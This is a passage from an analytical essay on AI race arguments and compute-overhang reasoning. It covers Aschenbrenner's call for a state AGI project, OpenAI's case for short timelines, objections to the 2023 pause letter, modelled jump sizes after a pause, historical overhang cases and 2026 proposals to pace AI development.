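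The Manhattan Project is a poor analogy for a cheap training run, because only a state could mount an effort of that size. Branwen retells a story from the physicist Edward Teller, in which Niels Bohr said in 1939 that separating the uranium for a bomb would mean turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later visited Los Alamos, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. A run costing $500 million, by contrast, was within reach of several companies, so a government that paid for one would have gained little that it could keep to itself. Even the atomic bomb gave the United States only a four-year lead, because spies helped the Soviet Union catch up.

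The Manhattan Project began in secret, before anyone had built a bomb, whereas Sputnik was a rival's public success. Branwen asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment. Branwen doubted that governments would, citing the American armed forces' restrictions on AI software and the coronavirus, which was keeping governments busy. Chinese companies showed more interest in AGI and less hostility to it than Western ones, but Branwen thought that easy money for surveillance and online shopping was drawing them away from other research.

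By 2022 Branwen was worried by signs that Chinese laboratories were becoming secretive, as they might in an arms race, but still thought China was probably overrated. The doubts about governments have held up so far, since companies and their lenders have paid for the largest known training runs.

### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, revived the call for a state project in June 2024 with a book-length essay, "Situational Awareness". He expected AGI by about 2027, followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his summary, Aschenbrenner (2024) says that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, that China is still a serious competitor and that the survival of the free world is at stake. He predicted that the American government would start some form of AGI project by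 2027 or 2028, because "No startup can handle superintelligence." He has founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he has a financial interest in the boom he predicted.

His reasoning resembles the 2020 case for racing, with countries in place of firms. Both assume that the lead will last, that others can trust the winner and that a rival would otherwise get there first. He bases the first premise on "decisive advantage" and the other two on the contrast between the free world and China.

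*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* challenges the assumption of a lasting lead. If AGI were a single machine that could do any task on command, governments would fight to keep everyone else away from it. But if it were more like a supply of intelligence that many industries combine with their own tools and data, a government could protect its military secrets without controlling the whole supply. The post says most military technologies are of this second kind. AI has developed similarly so far, with several companies selling similar models to many kinds of customers, but that could change if one developer's system began to improve much faster than the others. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions an earlier step in the argument, saying that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

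*Against Aschenbrenner* revives the worry about publishing. It argues that "Situational Awareness" helps create the dangerous world it claims only to describe, because it presents AI as a matter of national survival. The post draws on work by Nathan Sears, who studied how states responded to threats to humanity in the twentieth century and argued that they failed to remove those threats because they put national security ahead of humanity as a whole.

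This worry is stronger now than it was in 2020. Jones and Branwen made claims about what larger models could do, which a sceptical executive could ignore until somebody built one. A race between countries depends partly on what each government believes about the other's plans. An American official who becomes convinced that China is racing may start a project in response, and Chinese officials can then point to that project as a reason for their own. Neither step requires a demonstration, so an essay could do more to start this kind of race than to make Google train a larger model.

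## Overhang as a reason to scale early or not to pause

People also argued for building larger models quickly on grounds of safety. In July 2020 a LessWrong contributor called orthonormal remarked that building them at once would at least reduce the chance of a hardware overhang. The same reasoning later appeared in OpenAI's plans and in objections to a pause in AI development. It has three premises:

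1. Hardware keeps improving whether or not anyone trains large models.
2. After a late start or a long pause, developers could use the accumulated hardware at once, and AI's abilities would jump.
3. Gradual progress is safer than a jump.

If all three assumptions hold, developers should scale up early and governments shouldn't make them stop. But training a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 in 2020 would itself have caused a jump, so the argument also assumes that a jump does less harm while models are weak, which is plausible.

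### OpenAI's preference for short timelines

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argued that a gradual transition would give people time to understand AI, adapt the economy and regulate it. According to a passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives soon but improves slowly afterwards. They expected an early AGI to improve more slowly partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

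This confused one reader, who expected a large overhang if AGI arrived soon because developers would still have plenty of room to spend more on compute. Another replied that Altman probably meant hardware, since after a ten-year delay AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader was thinking of a spending overhang and the second of a runtime overhang. An early AGI could come with a large spending overhang and a small runtime overhang.

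*Taboo “compute overhang”* objected to this kind of misunderstanding but did not dispute the case for gradual progress. A commenter there suggested that OpenAI might have meant the post-AGI overhang, the room for an AGI to improve its own algorithms, and thought that shorter timelines clearly imply a smaller overhang of this kind.

That is doubtful, because an early AGI would probably also have cruder algorithms, with more left to improve. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats money, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as separate overhangs and concludes that developers can shrink one only by enlarging the others. If AGI requires a certain level of performance, developers who reach it early by spending heavily have less money left to add, but they have less efficient software to improve and a bigger cluster on which to run AI researchers. In this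 model, if AGI is close, higher investment can make the takeoff much faster, the opposite of what OpenAI hoped.

Some readers also doubted OpenAI's motives. One suspected that Altman was justifying what he already wanted to do. Another later asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would raise money for chip factories, as Altman was doing. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A suspicious motive doesn't make an argument wrong, but the question about chips is a good one, because more factories would add to the hardware that OpenAI claimed to worry about.

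OpenAI wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

### Objections to the 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose objected that the letter and most similar proposals covered software but not research on chips. Chip research would be much harder for governments to stop, because games, science and many businesses also use GPUs.

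Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, making it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Even if governments lifted the pause gradually, AI would still improve faster than it would have without one. Belrose also doubted that politicians would follow a careful schedule.

These figures are less alarming when compared with the normal growth of training runs. The compute used in the largest run has grown about fourfold a year since GPT-3, so the 16-fold increase after a ten-year pause would equal two years of normal growth. Price-performance would have improved by about 15% during the six-month pause proposed in the letter.

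Cheaper chips would also make a long pause harder to enforce. After ten years at Belrose's rate, the rental cost of GPT-4's final training run would fall from $81 million to about $5 million, and many more organisations could pay for it in secret.

### How large a jump a pause would allow

Belrose counted only improvements in chips, but developers might also keep buying more chips, and the possible jump depends heavily on whether they do. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year, and a rule forbids any increase for a time. The table shows how much larger the first run afterwards could be.

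| Length of pause | Budgets and chip production grow as usual | Budgets stay flat while chips improve | Nobody adds or replaces chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 1.15 times | No increase |
| 1 year | 4 times | 1.3 times | No increase |
| 5 years | 1,024 times | 4 times | No increase |
| 10 years | About 1 million times | 16 times | No increase |

A one-year pause that doesn't affect chip production allows a fourfold jump in training compute. That is half the size of the increase from PaLM to GPT-4, which happened without a pause. On the curve fitted to GPT-3, four times the compute lowers the loss by about 6%.

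The thousandfold jump after five years would be far more disruptive, but it is much less likely. It would require budgets for the largest training runs to keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, as they have in the past. That comes to about 80-fold over the pause, when no developer could use the money to train a larger model.

If a pause reduces chip purchases without ending them, a developer can partly catch up afterward. Suppose its stock normally grows from 1 unit to 4 in a year. If it buys half as many chips during a year-long pause, it ends the year with 2.5 units instead. It can then train a model with 2.5 times as much compute as before the pause, which puts it about four months behind the old trend. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the question of whether a laboratory that resumes larger runs catches up to where it would have been or only returns to its old rate of growth.

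Better methods could add to the jump. If a rule forbids only the largest runs, researchers can keep experimenting with smaller models. Crox estimates that methods improve by 200% a year, which is a threefold gain. Combined with a fourfold increase in compute, that would be equivalent to a twelvefold jump after one year. If the pause also stopped experiments, the gain from better methods would be smaller.

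Governments could spread out the jump in compute. If they let training runs grow sixfold a year after a one-year pause, developers would take about 3.4 years to use up a fourfold backlog. As Belrose pointed out, growth would still be faster than normal, though not sudden.

### Chips that AI paid for

The first premise is true of chip quality but much less true of quantity. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes the situation in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. GPU research had continued and Nvidia's H100 was about to come out, but GPUs were scarce, and many people had never managed to get even the older A100.

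Second Thoughts reported in May 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Better price-performance, at Belrose's rate, would account for only about a 3.3-fold increase. Most of the rest came from firms spending far more on AI chips, largely because larger models had turned out to be useful.

Scaling early uses up money that developers could have spent later, but its success also pays for factories and data centres that would not otherwise exist, which undermines orthonormal's remark. If a much better algorithm appears in 2027, it will have far more hardware to run on than if nobody had trained anything larger than GPT-3.

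If developers had stopped scaling at GPT-3 and resumed only in 2025, a firm willing to pay $440 million could have hoped to train a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute in a single step. But at the speed per GPU that Meta reached with Llama 3, it would have needed about 100,000 H100s to finish in 90 days. Nvidia would probably not have made that many without several years of demand from AI developers. The jump could still have been much larger than any that occurred, because the H100 was already in development before the AI boom.

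Branwen distinguished delays in spending from damage to chip production. Delays caused by a weak economy or a few hostile individuals could be made up later if hardware kept improving. A war over Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would set progress back for years and perhaps permanently. After floods in Thailand interrupted hard drive production, prices never returned to their earlier trend. Branwen explained that manufacturers become more efficient by making things, so when production stops, they also lose the efficiency they would have gained.

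A pause in training might not reduce demand for chips much, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading labs together probably used less than half. Other firms would still want chips to run existing models.

### How quickly developers could catch up

A lab can't necessarily use all the chips it owns for one enormous training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that a run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would need 800,000 H100s for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and by one estimate it used 44% of its compute to serve users. To start such a run after a pause, it would have had to take chips away from paying customers or wait for more.

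Epoch AI's best guess in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. A developer that stopped building during a pause would therefore need years to make up a hundredfold gap, and would also have to solve the networking and reliability problems that slowed earlier runs.

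A developer that kept building data centres during a pause would have them ready when it ended. The second premise is therefore most plausible when firms expect a short pause and keep investing. But developers would have little to catch up on after a short pause. A large jump would require years of heavy investment in capacity that developers were not allowed to use for training, and only firms with enough other uses for the chips could afford that.

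### Whether a smoother path is safer if it arrives sooner

Belrose defended the third premise by arguing that researchers make AI safe by testing it, finding faults and correcting them. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can study it with help from earlier, well-tested models. A large jump in strength leaves less time for this. Belrose also argued that safety research had achieved little before GPT-3 made experiments possible, and that a pause would bring back those conditions.

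The second point is weaker, because researchers could keep studying GPT-3 and the strongest existing models during a pause. By 2023 these included GPT-4. Researchers would not have newer models, but they would have more time to study each existing one.

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when the largest training run uses 64 times as much compute as today's, which would take three years if compute grew fourfold each year. The table illustrates the tradeoff between time and smooth growth by showing the size of the largest run at the end of each year.

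| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Pause in year 1, chips accumulate | 1, then 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Pause in year 3, chips accumulate | 4 | 16 | 16, then 64 | 256 |
| Pause in year 1, no new chips | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

If chips keep accumulating during a pause, an early pause doesn't change when the danger arrives or the last steps before it. A pause in year 3 makes the last step abrupt, but it also gives researchers an extra year with the 16-times model before that step. A pause delays the danger only if it also stops developers from adding chips.

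A pause doesn't bring danger forward in any of these cases. The overhang can cancel the delay, but AI would arrive sooner than it would have without the pause only if the pause had some further effect, such as driving research to less careful countries. Scaling early does bring the date forward. So the case for scaling early needs a stronger assumption than the case against a pause, namely that a smoother path is worth more than the time lost. OpenAI's statement gives reasons to value a smoother path but doesn't compare its value with that of the lost time.

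*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists overhangs among the ways that restraint could do harm, because a society might be unprepared for progress that had built up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, nevertheless supports serious efforts to make a slowdown possible. He argues that if safety research needs more time than developers allow it, refusing to slow down amounts to a plan to die.

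Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point of view of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. His main reason for speed is that people will otherwise go on dying, which does not depend on overhang. But one of his caveats, as summarised in Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, is that real pauses could build up compute overhangs that make the eventual deployment more explosive. A pause just before deployment carries a particular risk because every new chip could run more copies of the finished system.

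### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If other technologies had often advanced rapidly after a pause, that would be some reason to expect AI to do the same. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger looked for such cases in several hundred graphs from two collections, one of 135 technologies and one of 21 detailed case studies. To count as an overhang, a technology had to show steady progress, then a pause with an outside cause such as war or regulation, then rapid growth because its inputs had improved during the pause.

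Heninger found one partial example, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people spent much money on the record, and Heninger thought somebody might have used a jet engine earlier if the record had mattered more.

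The bandwidth of optical cables fits the expected pattern better, since it paused and then returned to its old trend. But it paused because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Neither case is evidence about what happens when a government stops a technology that could otherwise have improved.

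The United States stopped its legal alcohol industry from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing in general improved. Heninger could not find reliable costs for the period, but people drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. He also considered nuclear power, whose advocates hope that lighter regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper, returning costs to the level of the 1960s. They don't expect costs to fall by the several further orders of magnitude that the 1960s trend would have brought by now.

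Heninger suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 the Asilomar conference replaced the ban with strict guidelines. A ban also discourages investors and sends talented people into other fields. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, that input improves more slowly too. This applies to AI, which is a large part of the market for GPUs, but not to racing cars, which were a negligible part of the market for jet engines.

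Heninger concluded that an overhang after an AI pause was plausible but not the most likely result. That is reasonable, but the several hundred graphs make the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of them show no outside pause, and he did not count the ones that do, so nobody can work out how often a pause leads to a jump.

AI may also differ from the technologies Heninger studied. A commenter under AI Impacts' post pointed out that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so when a ban on that research ends, there is nothing to catch up with. AI's bottleneck may instead be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. In the LessWrong discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, readers proposed the American navy between the world wars as another example of overhang. Heninger answered that the size of a navy depends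 mostly on the international situation, and that the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

### Proposals to pace AI in 2026

The question became more practical on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* reports that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the plan within hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes the plan's three steps: independent reviewers inside companies, shared safety standards within democratic countries, and eventually global agreements.

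Whether a slowdown of this kind would create an overhang depends on chip purchases. Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, an investment manager's analysis, attributes growing demand for compute mainly to better models and wider use. Invesco thought a real slowdown would threaten the first source, but expected wider use to keep demand growing anyway. An executive quoted by PYMNTS similarly said that most business customers were not using the newest models. If they are right, the world's stock of chips would keep growing during a slowdown, and the possible jump would be closer to the fourfold case than to the case with no new chips.

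Rules could limit chips as well as training. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on companies' inputs and methods, such as their compute or their use of AI to automate research, as the most representative kind of pacing proposal. A laboratory could keep stockpiling chips under a limit on the compute it uses for training, but not under a limit on the compute it owns. Even an ownership limit might only move the chips to cloud companies, which could rent them to the laboratory as soon as the limit ended.

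Developers' self-imposed pauses have been too short for overhang to matter much. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a four-week pause would allow the next run to be about 11% larger.
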